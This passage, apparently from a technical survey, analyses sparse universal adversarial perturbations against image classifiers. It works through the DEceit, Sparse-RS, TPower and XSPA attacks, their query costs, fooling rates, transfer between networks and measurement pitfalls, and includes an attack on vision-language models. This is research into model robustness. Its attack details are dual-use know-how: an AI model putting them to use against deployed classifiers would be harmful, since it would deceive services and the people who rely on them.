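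DEceit adds each candidate perturbation to a large set of images and counts how many change label. The attacker therefore needs only the model's predicted labels, whereas the one-pixel attack also needs its probabilities. The count doesn't include images that move towards a decision boundary without crossing it, but this matters less with thousands of images, since some will usually be close to a boundary already.

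In each generation, DEceit makes one new candidate for every existing candidate $u$:

1. Mutation combines other candidates into $w = a + F(b-c)$.
2. Crossover averages the result with the old candidate, giving $\frac{1}{2}u + \frac{1}{2}w$.
3. Repair rounds fractional positions up to whole numbers. It replaces any position outside the image, and any colour change beyond the amplitude bound, with a random value inside the limits.
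4. Selection replaces the old candidate if the new one fools at least as many images.

For example, take a single pixel and write each candidate as column, row, and changes to red, green and blue. Let

$$a = (100, 60, 40, -20, 10), \quad b = (180, 90, 100, 50, -30), \quad c = (140, 50, 60, 80, 10).$$

With $F = 0.5$, mutation gives $w = (120, 80, 60, -35, -10)$. If the old candidate is $u = (61, 20, 0, 35, 50)$, averaging it with $w$ gives $(90.5, 50, 30, 0, 20)$. After rounding, the new candidate adds 30 to the red value and 20 to the blue value of the pixel in column 91 and row 50.

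DEceit changes this procedure in two ways. It picks $F$ at random for each new candidate, either 0.5 for a small step or 2 for a large one. It also starts each mutation from either a random candidate $a$ or the best candidate found so far. Each member of the population keeps its starting point as long as its new candidates survive selection and switches after a failure. Late in the search, most new candidates fail, so members switch almost every generation.

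The large steps often amount to a random restart, because repair replaces any number that lands outside its allowed range with a random one. Suppose the initial values are independent and uniform over their ranges, and mutation starts from a random candidate. With $F = 2$, about 29% of the numbers in the first generation then land outside their range, and all five numbers for a pixel stay within range only 18% of the time. With $F = 0.5$, only about 2% land outside.

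### Averaging positions

Averaging makes more sense for colours than for positions. If adding 40 to a pixel works and adding 60 works, adding 50 probably works too. But the average of the positions (20, 30) and (200, 190) is (110, 110), a pixel that neither candidate used and that may have a completely different effect.

Averaging positions can help if neighbouring pixels have similar effects and the two candidates already use pixels close to each other. This is plausible for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all over the image, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test it. In ordinary differential evolution, crossover copies each number from either the old candidate or the mutated one. Copying whole pixels this way, instead of single numbers, would preserve positions that had already worked.

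The order of the pixels in the list causes another problem. Suppose one candidate lists the pixels (10, 10) and (200, 200), and another lists them in reverse. Both represent the same set, but averaging them gives (105, 105) twice. Sorting the pixels by position would prevent this particular mistake. Ghosh and colleagues describe their encoding as one-to-one, which suggests a fixed order at the start, but they do not mention sorting the list again after crossover.

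The example also shows that DEceit can change fewer than $k$ pixels, although Ghosh and colleagues define the problem as requiring exactly $k$ changed pixels. Two entries with the same position change only one pixel, and none of the repairs checks for duplicates.

If the initial positions are random, only about one ten-pixel candidate in 1,100 would contain a duplicate. A list of 5,000 random positions would contain about 4,760 different pixels, and a list of 50,176 would cover 63% of the image. Averaging could make duplicates more common by pulling positions together. When the list covers the full image, DEceit avoids duplicates if every candidate lists the pixels in the same order, because mutation and averaging then leave the positions unchanged.

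An attack whose $k$ pixels include duplicates changes fewer than $k$ pixels. The published pixel counts are therefore upper limits instead of exact numbers, but this does not weaken a claim that $k$ pixels are enough.

### The cost in queries

Ghosh and colleagues used 50 candidates, 50 generations and 20,000 images from the ImageNet training set. The search therefore requires

$$50 \times 50 \times 20{,}000 = 50{,}000{,}000$$

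classifications. Scoring the initial population takes another million, and the attacker also has to classify the 20,000 clean images once for comparison. At 1,000 images per second, this would take about 14 hours. An attacker with their own copy of the model could manage this, but the owner of an online service would probably notice 51 million queries.

The search tests only 2,500 new perturbations. Nearly all the computation goes into measuring each one on 20,000 images, which gives an accurate score. Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether they test every candidate on the same images. If they drew a new sample each time, the measured fooling rate would have a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, so a slightly worse candidate could sometimes replace a better one.

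They also prove that the running time grows in proportion to the number of changed pixels. But they treat classification time as a constant in the proof, and in practice it makes up most of the running time. In their image-specific attacks on VGG16, the average time rose only from 95 seconds for ten pixels to 174 seconds for all 50,176.

### Fooling rates

Ghosh and colleagues tested the perturbations on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and reported the median of 11 runs. Each rate in the table is for the network on which they computed the perturbation.

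| Pixels | Largest change | VGG16 | Inception V3 | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±128 | 46.79% | 44.23% | 44.44% |
| 100 | ±30 | 56.22% | 52.86% | 54.55% |
| 1,000 | ±20 | 62.05% | 53.11% | 57.69% |
| 5,000 | ±10 | 65.66% | 59.55% | 61.56% |
| 10,000 | ±10 | 68.95% | 63.25% | 66.89% |
| 50,176 | ±10 | 83.96% | 83.03% | 84.96% |

The fooling rate rises with the number of pixels changed, but the amplitude bound also falls in the first four rows, so only the last three rows isolate the effect of the pixel count. On VGG16, raising the count from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 3.3 percentage points, and changing the remaining 80% of the pixels adds another 15.

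With all pixels in use, DEceit had a surprisingly high fooling rate on VGG16, above the 78.3% that the original white-box algorithm reached with the same bound. It used no gradients and tested 2,500 new candidates in a space with 250,880 dimensions. The ten-pixel result is even more surprising, because a fixed pattern covering 0.02% of the image changed the label of nearly half the photographs. Ghosh and colleagues also report that the perturbations transferred between networks with little loss, and that denoising the images only partly undid the attack.

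### Do the PSNR figures fit?

Ghosh and colleagues report the PSNR of each perturbed set, which makes it possible to check how large the changes were. If the changes are spread evenly between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, their average square is $\beta^2/3$. For ten pixels and a bound of 128, this gives

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{10}{50{,}176} \times \frac{128^2}{3} \approx 1.09, \qquad \text{PSNR} \approx 47.8 \text{ dB}.$$

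The reported PSNR for VGG16 is 65.12 dB. The table compares the reported and calculated PSNR for every setting, and gives the root-mean-square change per colour value that the reported PSNR implies.

| Pixels | Largest change | Reported PSNR, VGG16 | PSNR for evenly spread changes | Implied change, levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±128 | 65.12 dB | 47.8 dB | 10.0 |
| 100 | ±30 | 56.76 dB | 50.4 dB | 8.3 |
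| 1,000 | ±20 | 48.25 dB | 43.9 dB | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | ±10 | 44.16 dB | 42.9 dB | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | ±10 | 38.96 dB | 39.9 dB | 6.4 |
| 50,176 | ±10 | 33.14 dB | 32.9 dB | 5.6 |

The values agree closely when every pixel may change. This suggests that duplicates were not a serious problem there, since changing only 63% of the pixels would give about 34.9 dB. The gap is largest for ten pixels, where the implied change is only 10 levels. The limit is 128 levels, and evenly spread changes would give 74.

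This may be because the search settled on small changes, or on one large change and many tiny ones. A change of 55 levels to a single colour value, with the other 29 values almost unchanged, would give the same PSNR. Ghosh and colleagues may also have measured perturbations with a lower amplitude bound than the one they state, or miscalculated the PSNR of the sparse images. The published information is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

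Some other factors cannot explain the gap on their own. Clipping would raise the PSNR by only about 1.3 dB if all original values were equally common. Duplicates would not be enough either, because even changing a single pixel by amounts spread evenly up to ±128 would give 57.8 dB. A scaling error in the formula would shift every row by the same amount, but the last row fits.

If the changes really averaged 10 levels, the ten-pixel perturbation would have a total L1 change of at most about 300 levels, roughly 5,000 times less than a dense perturbation of ±10. A fooling rate of 47% would be remarkable for so small a change. Changes close to 128 levels would make that rate easier to believe, but the reported PSNR would then be wrong.

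### The ablation and the image-specific tests

To test which parts of DEceit matter, Ghosh and colleagues compared it with simpler searches on VGG16 and Inception V3. Random changes to 200 random pixels did worst. Using differential evolution to choose the colours at 200 fixed random positions did better. Searches that also optimised the positions had higher fooling rates while changing only ten pixels by up to 128 levels, so choosing the right positions made up for changing fewer pixels.

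Differential evolution also beat a genetic algorithm and CMA-ES, another evolutionary method. Changing either the step size or the starting point alone helped little, but changing both gave a considerable improvement. Ghosh and colleagues show the results only as a bar chart. None of the variants isolates the averaging crossover, so the comparison cannot show whether averaging positions helps or hurts.

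DEceit becomes an image-specific attack when the set contains only one image. On Inception V3, this version changed the label of 46.12% of images by altering one pixel, while the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues changed 37.25%. DEceit's universal attack changed slightly fewer on the same network, 44.23%, by altering ten pixels. In a dense setting, the image-specific version and an earlier genetic attack both fooled the network on every image, but DEceit needed an average of 535 queries compared with 11,081 for the genetic attack.

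The comparison with SparseFool is less informative. Both attacks fooled Inception V3 on 100% of images, but DEceit could change up to 7,024 pixels, the average number SparseFool changed in this test. That is 14% of a 224 by 224 image, whereas Modas and colleagues reported that SparseFool changed a median of 0.18% of pixels on VGG-16.

### Swapping pixels at random

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler search that keeps only one candidate, a set of $k$ pixels with a colour for each. Its attack on freely chosen pixels is image-specific. At each step, it randomly swaps a few pixels in the set for others in the image and gives the new ones random colours. It keeps the new set only if the loss improves. The attack sets every colour channel of the chosen pixels to either 0 or 255, so it replaces their values instead of adding to them.

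Swapping pixels avoids both problems with positions in DEceit. A swap never averages two positions, and it keeps the number of changed pixels at exactly $k$ because the new pixels always come from outside the current set. The number of swaps per step falls during the search, from eight at the start to one at the end for a budget of 50 pixels.

The attack needs the model's scores as well as its labels, since its loss is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. With at most 10,000 queries per image, it fooled VGG-16 on 97.6% of correctly classified ImageNet images by changing 50 pixels. It used 737 queries on average, and half of the images took 88 or fewer. With 150 pixels, it fooled the network on every image. It also outperformed a white-box attack that used projected gradient descent.

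An attacker could use the 51 million classifications of one DEceit run to attack about 69,000 images individually. A universal perturbation is worthwhile only if the attacker has more images than that or cannot query the model at the time of the attack.

Croce and colleagues give a theoretical reason why random swaps can find good pixels quickly. For a linear score with $d$ on–off features, suppose that the attacker would be satisfied with any $k$ of the $m$ most useful ones. Swapping one feature at a time, the expected number of queries is less than

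$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k}.$$

With $d = 150{,}528$, $k = 50$ and $m = 5{,}000$, this is about 9,000 queries, whereas measuring every feature separately would take about 150,000. The search needs fewer queries because it accepts good features instead of looking for the best ones. The result does not carry over directly to neural networks, though Croce and colleagues argue that it approximately holds near a given image, where many networks behave almost linearly.

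### Universal patches and frames

Croce and colleagues restricted the pixels in their universal attacks to a patch or a frame. They did not report a universal attack whose pixels could be scattered anywhere in the image, although scoring the swaps on a batch of images instead of one would be a straightforward extension.

The patches measure 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. The attacker chooses the colours once and places the patch at a random position in each image. Because the position varies, a patch is not a universal perturbation in the strict sense of one fixed change. The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker wants all images to receive the same wrong label.

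The search fits each patch to 30 images at a time and draws new images and positions every 10,000 steps. Its 100,000 steps require 3 million classifications, about 6% as many as DEceit requires. Croce and colleagues tested the patches on 500 images at 100 random positions each and averaged the results over ten target classes. On VGG, their update rule sent 70.8% of the images to the target class, and a variant that used updates from an earlier attack reached 72.9%. Two methods that estimated gradients from queries reached 35.1% and 45.8%.

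A frame covers the border of the image, so it always occupies the same positions. It is therefore a sparse universal perturbation with a prescribed support, except that it replaces the colours instead of adding to them. The frames in these experiments covered about 3% to 5% of the pixels.

Croce and colleagues also computed universal frames with gradients from 200 training images. With these frames applied, VGG assigned 99.4% of 5,000 new images to the target class, and ResNet assigned 99.8%. A universal attack can evidently succeed without choosing pixel positions, at least if the attacker can use gradients and replace a few percent of the image with any colours. The frame also leaves the main object untouched, so the attack does not work by hiding it.

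### A single sample in a power trace

The smallest budget, $k=1$, appears in work on encryption devices. Such a device's power use depends partly on the data it is processing, so an eavesdropper can record the power use and train a neural network to recover the secret key from it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, used adversarial perturbations to prevent this. They used the one-pixel attack to change one of the 5,200 time samples in each recording, or trace.

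A separate perturbation was computed for each of 10,000 traces, all aimed at the same class. Most of the perturbations fell around three positions, near samples 1,900, 2,560 and 4,300. Near the two positions examined, the changes were also similar in size and clustered at the upper and lower ends of the allowed range. The positions were much the same for two types of neural network.

Gu and colleagues call the perturbations near these positions universal, but they did not optimise one perturbation over all the traces or report the fooling rate of a single fixed change. They showed that one-sample perturbations for different traces share positions and sizes, so a universal one probably exists.

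Like the centred MNIST digits, these recordings are unusually well suited to a universal attack. Gu and colleagues aligned them with a trigger signal, so each sample position corresponds to nearly the same stage of the encryption in every recording.

The practical defence changed more than one sample. Gu and colleagues inserted up to two extra instructions at each of the three places in the encryption program, varying the number from run to run. The networks recovered the key from 300 to 340 unprotected traces, but neither could recover it from 10,000 protected ones, even after training on protected traces. Inserting instructions at random places also stopped one network, but the other still recovered the key from about 2,650 traces. Extra instructions shift everything after them in time, so the results do not measure the effect of the perturbation alone.

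A separate perturbation for each trace made the device less secure. A network trained on the altered traces needed only about 20 traces to recover the key, compared with about 100 before, because the perturbations had become a clue to the correct label. A perturbation that is the same in every trace cannot reveal the label in this way.

### An evolutionary method without a pixel limit

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm for universal perturbations that does not limit the number of changed pixels. Each candidate has its own entry for every colour value in the image, 150,528 in total. Its fitness is

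$$\Gamma(v) - \lambda \max(0, \|v\| - \epsilon),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the misclassification rate, $\epsilon$ is a limit on the size of the perturbation and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The limit shrinks from 85 to 35 during the search. The results give the perturbation's size as an L2 norm.

The method is less sparse than two of its features suggest. Most entries start at zero, and a step called pixel cleaning resets random entries to zero while the perturbation is too large. But mutation gives new random values to 0.5% of the entries in the selected candidates, about 750 at a time, so the number of nonzero entries can also grow. The results do not include a count of changed pixels, and the paper leaves controlling sparsity to future work.

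With 50 candidates, 64 generations and batches of 64 images, the method uses about 205,000 classifications, roughly 250 times fewer than DEceit. A perturbation fitted to GoogLeNet reduced that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 81.1% to 58.2%.

Much of this effect may come from the random starting values. In the run the paper illustrates, the classifier already misclassified 33 of 64 images with the first generation's perturbation, and it misclassified 35 with the last generation's. The L2 norm fell from about 110 to about 40, so evolution mainly made the perturbation smaller.

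## Why one sparse pattern works on many images and models

Gradient steps, power iteration and evolutionary search have all produced sparse patterns that change a classifier's prediction on many images. Some of these patterns also work on networks that were not used in the search. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some based on measurements and others on inspecting a few heat maps or perturbations.

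### Shared directions at decision boundaries

The oldest explanation, which comes from work on dense attacks, is that the decision boundaries around many images share certain directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled CaffeNet far more often with random combinations of 100 such directions than with completely random vectors. A sparse perturbation could work for the same reason if enough of it lies along these directions.

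Random positions would not make a perturbation follow shared directions closely. Suppose an attacker changes 2,509 colour values of a 224 by 224 image at full strength, with random positions and signs. If all original values are equally common, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 7,400 after clipping. Its component within the space spanned by any given 100 directions would have a length of about 190, a tenth of the length that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used. Well-chosen positions could make this component much larger, but neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Kuvshinova and colleagues measured how closely their perturbations follow shared directions. The whole perturbation is also nearly four times as long as the random vectors that fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, so its size alone may account for some of the effect.

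Modas and colleagues built SparseFool around the low average curvature of decision boundaries. Low curvature helps explain why treating a boundary as flat works for a single image. It does not explain why one perturbation works on many images, because the flat boundaries near different images can face in different directions.

Evidence from dense attacks may not apply to sparse ones. The thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes to every pixel did not resist sparse perturbations. It concludes that the two kinds of attack exploit different image features.

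### Disturbances that spread through the layers

Another explanation is that a small disturbance near the input grows as it passes through the network. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, examined this with propagation maps. They ran the clean image and the altered image through a ResNet and compared the feature maps, the grids of numbers that each filter in a layer produces. For layer $i$ and filter $k$, the map is

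$$PM_i = \max_k \big(F_{i,k} - F^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\big),$$

where $F$ and $F^{\text{adv}}$ are the feature maps for the clean and altered images. A second version averages over the filters instead of taking the maximum. As printed, both formulas keep the sign of the difference, so the first would miss places where the attack only raises the output. The abstract refers to absolute differences, so the sign may be a slip in the formula.

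In a successful attack on a CIFAR-10 image, the effect of one pixel began in a small area and spread until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last layer's map. The effect became strong in some filters, but the average difference stayed roughly constant from layer to layer.

The disturbance from a failed attack often spreads in the same way as the disturbance from a successful one. When Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel in one picture, the disturbance faded almost completely before the last layer. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and reduced the classifier's confidence from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In a third, it spread widely, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were very similar, except that the pixels changed in successful attacks tended to be closer to the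 centre of the image.

The spread has been measured, but it can't be a sufficient explanation because it does not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The maps also come from image-specific attacks, so they do not show whether one fixed pixel disturbs the last layer similarly across images.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the position matters. They took each successful one-pixel attack and made the same change at a random pixel or at one of the eight neighbouring pixels.

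| Network | Original attack | Random pixel | Neighbouring pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 59% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| ResNet | 33% | 3.1% | 31.3% |

The last two columns appear to be shares of the successful attacks, so about two thirds of the neighbouring pixels failed. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields (the small areas of the image that units in the network respond to) rather than in individual pixels. This interpretation is plausible because neighbouring pixels feed into many of the same units.

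If changing each of ten random pixels had an independent 3.1% chance of fooling the model, at least one change would succeed 27% of the time. In practice, the effects of pixel changes interact, and these rates apply only to small images that were already vulnerable to a one-pixel attack. The calculation still suggests how a pattern of many scattered pixels could work on varied images even though changing just one pixel usually fails.

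### Heat maps before and after an attack

Ghosh and colleagues used Grad-CAM to look for changes inside VGG16. Grad-CAM combines a late layer's feature maps into a heat map of the areas that contribute most to a class score. They published heat maps for six images on which their universal perturbations had fooled the model. Changing ten pixels hardly altered most of the heat maps. The differences were easier to see when all pixels were changed, but their extent varied from image to image.

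From this, Ghosh and colleagues infer that the network's internal representation stayed almost the same and that a small shift was enough to change the label. They suggest that the network generalises less well on some classes, which makes it easier to fool on those classes. If so, a universal perturbation only needs to shift many fragile predictions slightly and does not have to disrupt the recognition of every object.

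The heat maps are weak evidence for this. A coarse map can look the same while the underlying features change, and all six examples are successful attacks, with no failures to compare them to. A direct test would measure the gap between the two highest class scores on each clean image and check whether images with small gaps are the ones that change label.

The heat maps and the propagation maps measure different things, so they can seem to disagree about how far a sparse change reaches. Vargas and Su altered one of 1,024 pixels and plotted the largest change in any filter. Ghosh and colleagues altered ten of 50,176 pixels and plotted a weighted sum over filters.

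### Shared structure in the images

A fixed set of positions could also work because the inputs share a layout. This explanation is convincing for centred MNIST digits and for power traces aligned in time. Photographs also share some layout because their subjects are often near the centre. This may be why successful one-pixel attacks cluster there.

The patterns that TPower found in photographs do not support this explanation. If the attack relied on where objects usually appear, the dots should gather near the centre, but Kuvshinova and colleagues describe most of the patterns as resembling Sobol points, which cover a square evenly. They made this comparison by eye and did not measure the spacing.

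The thesis reports that sparse perturbations share some semantic information across images and networks. But this finding comes from a visual analysis of image-specific attacks, which, unlike universal ones, can perturb different positions depending on where the object is in each image.

Kuvshinova and colleagues offer a different reason for the even spread, which is that small patches scattered over the image disturb the receptive fields more uniformly than a few large ones. This agrees with Vargas and Su's interpretation and would also mean many different scattered arrangements of dots could work.

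### The grid on the vision transformer

The perturbation computed on ViT forms a nearly regular grid along the borders of the transformer's square patches, which usually measure 16 by 16 pixels in the base model.

Some repetition is expected because ViT multiplies every patch by the same matrix, so a pixel at a given position within its patch always enters the calculation with the same weights. If that position has a strong effect in one patch, it will probably have a strong effect in others, and an attack on the first encoder layer will tend to select it repeatedly. This does not explain why the selected positions lie along the patch borders. Kuvshinova and colleagues also don't report how many of the selected pixels are on borders. About 23% of the pixels in a 16 by 16 patch lie on its outer edge, so the share among selected pixels would have to be well above that to confirm the preference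 for borders that the picture suggests.

The grid shows that architecture affects which pattern the algorithm finds, but the pattern can still work on other architectures. The ViT perturbation fooled ResNet101, which has no such patches, on 98.28% of images. It fooled ViT on 52.50% and DeiT, the other transformer, on only 32.79%. The perturbation from InceptionV3, a convolutional network, fooled ViT on 58.31% of images, more than ViT's own perturbation did.

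### Transfer between models

Kuvshinova and colleagues tested each of their nine perturbations on the other eight models. The table gives the fooling rates for each attacked model, with the source of the perturbation in brackets.

| Attacked model | Own perturbation | Lowest from another model | Highest from another model | Average of the other eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet101 | 94.57% | 75.97% (DeiT) | 98.28% (ViT) | 88.6% |
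| WideResNet101 | 94.36% | 71.45% (EfficientNetB3) | 96.62% (InceptionV3) | 88.3% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.11% | 75.36% (DeiT) | 93.94% (InceptionV3) | 82.7% |
| ResNet152 | 94.84% | 66.03% (EfficientNetB3) | 97.19% (ViT) | 80.5% |
| InceptionV3 | 85.04% | 41.02% (EfficientNetB3) | 63.72% (ViT) | 53.8% |
| ViT | 52.50% | 17.29% (DenseNet161) | 58.31% (InceptionV3) | 29.8% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 37.09% | 15.29% (DenseNet161) | 40.64% (DeiT) | 24.9% |
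| DeiT | 43.37% | 16.66% (DenseNet161) | 32.79% (ViT) | 23.0% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.22% | 8.64% (WideResNet101) | 14.65% (InceptionV3) | 10.3% |

For six of the nine models, a perturbation computed on another model fooled the model on more images than its own did. InceptionV3's perturbation, for example, fooled ResNet101 on 98.01% of images, compared with 94.57% for the one computed on ResNet101. The gap is larger when both perturbations use single pixels, as InceptionV3's does, because the single-pixel version computed on ResNet101 reached only 89.85%. A model's own perturbation can be less effective because TPower maximises the disturbance in a hidden layer, not the fooling rate.

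The sparse perturbations transferred better than the dense ones for 61 of the 72 model pairs. The 10-level limit on the dense perturbations may account for much of the difference.

The models also take images of different sizes, so Kuvshinova and colleagues cropped perturbations to their centre or padded them with zeros. Padding a 224 by 224 perturbation to fit InceptionV3 or EfficientNetB3 leaves the outer 44% of the image unchanged, so the changed values amount to 2.8% of the pixel count instead of 5%. This probably lowers the transfer rates to both models. The best transferred perturbation on EfficientNetB3 came from InceptionV3 and needed hardly any padding, because the two models' inputs are almost the same size.

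Cropping InceptionV3's perturbation to the ResNets' smaller input size removes 44% of the dots but keeps their density the same. The photographs are also scaled differently at that size, so the remaining dots fall on different parts of the picture. The perturbation still fooled all three ResNets on more than 95% of images, so its success on these models does not depend on precise alignment with the image content.

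Ghosh and colleagues computed ten-pixel perturbations on VGG16 and GoogLeNet, then tested each on the other network. The fooling rates were 42.97% and 45.49%, compared with 46.79% and 44.44% on the original networks. With 5,000 pixels, the rates were 60.55% and 65.21% after the exchange, compared with 65.66% and 61.56% before. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the perturbations transfer well because the search used only the networks' outputs. TPower also transferred well to several networks despite using gradients, so good transfer does not require a black-box search.

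### A shared weakness or a reaction to strong dots

These transfer rates may arise because the algorithms found a weakness that many networks share, or because some networks misclassify images with almost any scatter of heavily altered pixels.

For TPower, the second reading explains much of the pattern. If the networks react to strong dots in general, the fooling rate should depend mainly on the attacked model, and it does. Average fooling rates range from 10.3% to 88.6% across attacked models, but only from 44.9% (DenseNet161) to 65.6% (InceptionV3) across the source models of the perturbations. For example, EfficientNetB3's perturbation fooled its own network on only 15.22% of images but ResNet101 on 76.74%.

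Perturbations from InceptionV3 have the highest average fooling rate, followed by those from ViT, although Kuvshinova and colleagues say that perturbations from transformers and EfficientNets transfer best. They attribute the EfficientNets' resistance to transferred perturbations to their design by automated search, but transformers, which were not designed that way, also resisted most of these perturbations.

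The source model still matters when the target is more resistant. DenseNet161's perturbation fooled ViT on 17.29% of images, while InceptionV3's fooled it on 58.31%, although both change single pixels at full strength and with similar density. The arrangement, colours or signs of the dots must therefore make a difference. Kuvshinova and colleagues report no control with equally strong dots at random positions, so how much the search contributes is unknown.

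Positions probably matter more for ten-pixel perturbations. The ablation by Ghosh and colleagues suggests this, and if their PSNR figures are right, the changes were too small to count as strong dots.

### Sparse transfer at low amplitude

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) compares low-amplitude attacks that use ResNet-50 as the source model. The attacks compute a separate perturbation for each image, changing about 10% of the pixels by at most 10 levels.

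A version of Sparse-PGD succeeded on 99.95% of images on ResNet-50, but averaged only 20.27% on five other convolutional networks and 6.93% on five transformers. Song and Jung obtained better transfer by training a neural network to generate the perturbations. They increased the penalty on changed pixels when the perturbations covered more than 10% of the image and reduced it when the perturbations covered less. Their best version averaged 42.09% on the convolutional networks and 13.45% on the transformers.

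TPower reached much higher success rates on several networks, using a single perturbation for all images and changing half as large a share of the pixels. The studies use different models and measures of success, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of TPower's transfer comes from full-strength changes rather than sparsity.

Song and Jung also found evidence that positions matter. During training, the generator keeps dropping some pixels and adding others. Song and Jung restored the pixels dropped since the previous round and compared this with adding the same number of random pixels. In the middle of ordinary training, restoring the dropped pixels gave a transfer success rate 5.9 percentage points higher on average. This comes from a single training run, but it directly measures how much certain positions help against other networks.

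### Fixed positions in vision-language models

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed layout on vision-language models, which process images and text together. The attack changes 1,532 pixels, about 1.04% of a 384 by 384 image, along two crossing lines. The X shape is the same in every image, but the attack optimises the pixel values separately for each one. It is therefore an image-specific attack with a universal support.

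Hu and colleagues compared the X with an attack that chose the same number of pixels in each image according to their gradients. Both attacks could change pixel values by up to a quarter of the full range. On 300 photographs, the freely chosen pixels produced the target class 94.44% of the time, and the X produced it 83.44% of the time. Fixing the positions alone thus lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.78 to 14.44.

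Moving the centre of the X or changing its angle made little difference, but thicker lines and closer pixels made the attack much stronger. The number of changed pixels seems to matter more here than their exact positions. Position may matter more for a universal attack, which can't optimise the values for each image to compensate for a poor position.

Hu and colleagues also took perturbations computed on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and applied them to models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4's scores for caption consistency fell from 70.2 to 11.6 on OpenFlamingo but only from 75.0 to 59.0 on one version of BLIP-2. These scores are uncertain because GPT-4 and a smaller GPT model agreed only moderately in a test on 60 captions.

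The chosen target rarely transferred to the captioning and question-answering models. Among 214 suitable images, the attack made CLIP predict the target class for 177. None of the captions mentioned the target category, and the question-answering model gave at least one target answer for only nine images.

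## How success is measured and which published figures can be compared

On EfficientNetB3, Kuvshinova and colleagues report a fooling rate of 15.22% and an attack success rate of 9.66% for the same perturbation on the same test images. The two differ because the attack success rate leaves out images that the network misclassified to begin with. If image $x_i$ has the true label $y_i$, then

$$\text{ASR}(v) = \frac{\#\{i : c(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } c(x_i+v) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : c(x_i) = y_i\}}.$$

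The two rates are related through the network's accuracy on clean images, $a$. If $u$ is the share of initially misclassified images whose label changes, the fooling rate is

$$\text{FR} = a \cdot \text{ASR} + (1-a)\,u.$$

EfficientNetB3 typically classifies about 82% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. With $a = 0.82$, the two published rates imply that the perturbation changed the label of about 41% of the images the network had already got wrong ($u$), but of fewer than 10% of those it had got right. The images that were already wrong account for nearly half of the fooling rate, although an attacker gains little by swapping one wrong label for another. On ResNet152 the two rates differ by only 0.6 percentage points, because the attack works on almost every image.

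Papers also use these names inconsistently. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks classifiers of radar images, uses "fooling rate" for the formula above but averages it over classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines attack success rate as the share of images from other classes that the network assigns to a chosen target class. A perturbation that causes 90% of images to be misclassified but sends only 30% to the target class could therefore have a success rate of 90% or 30%, depending on the definition. Hu and colleagues combine both meanings, counting only the target class as a success when an image has a valid target and any wrong label when it does not.

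### Separate images for fitting, tuning and testing

Measuring a perturbation's success on the images used to fit it overstates that success, because the perturbation may exploit features peculiar to those images. Choosing the best-scoring setting causes a similar bias. Kuvshinova and colleagues compared six values of $q$, three sizes of square and ten values of another setting, presumably the layer, or 180 combinations per network. If all 180 had a true fooling rate of 50%, each rate measured on 256 images would have a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and the best of 180 independent measurements would average about 58%. On 5,000 images, the best would average about 52%. The real bias would probably be smaller, because the attacker scores every setting on the same images and the errors are partly correlated.

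Kuvshinova and colleagues avoided both problems by making their final measurements on 44,744 other images. Ghosh and colleagues fitted their perturbations on ImageNet's training images and tested them on the validation images. They do not mention a separate set for tuning, but DEceit has few settings to tune, so any bias is probably small.

### Dense baselines at a lower amplitude

TPower could use the full 255 levels, while the dense attacks were limited to 10, so the published comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a limit of 10 as a popular choice, and using it makes the dense results comparable with earlier work on dense attacks.

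Neither budget contains the other, because the sparse perturbation exceeds the amplitude limit and the dense one changes too many pixels. After clipping, the sparse perturbation has an L2 norm of about 7,400, nearly twice that of a dense perturbation at 10 levels, but its L1 norm is about a fifth as large. The comparison still shows that a network tested only against small changes may be much more vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels.

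The comparison also includes a dense attack that uses stochastic gradient steps to maximise the classifier's loss. Its fooling rates were 8% to 19%. Kuvshinova and colleagues explain that this attack needs more images than there are classes, so more than 1,000, while their own method needs only 256. The comparison is fair for an attacker who has only 256 images, but their attacker also had 5,000 images for choosing settings, and the gradient attack could have used those for fitting.

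Dense attacks do far better at the same 10-level limit when they have more data. On ResNet152, the gradient attack reached a fooling rate of 15.05%, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 84.0% in 2016 with 10,000 images. On Inception V3, the gradient attack reached 13.11% and TPower 85.04%, while Ghosh and colleagues list rates of 82.70% and 90.37% for two dense attacks that train a neural network to generate perturbations. These results come from separate experiments, possibly with different trained weights, but they suggest that much of TPower's lead over the gradient attack is due to the small fitting set.

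### What happens with more fitting images

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Review*, Avdovic and Ulbrich (2025) tested how the choice of method depends on sample size. They ran two dense methods, the 2016 algorithm and Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular-vector method, on four relatively recent, compact networks with ImageNet images.

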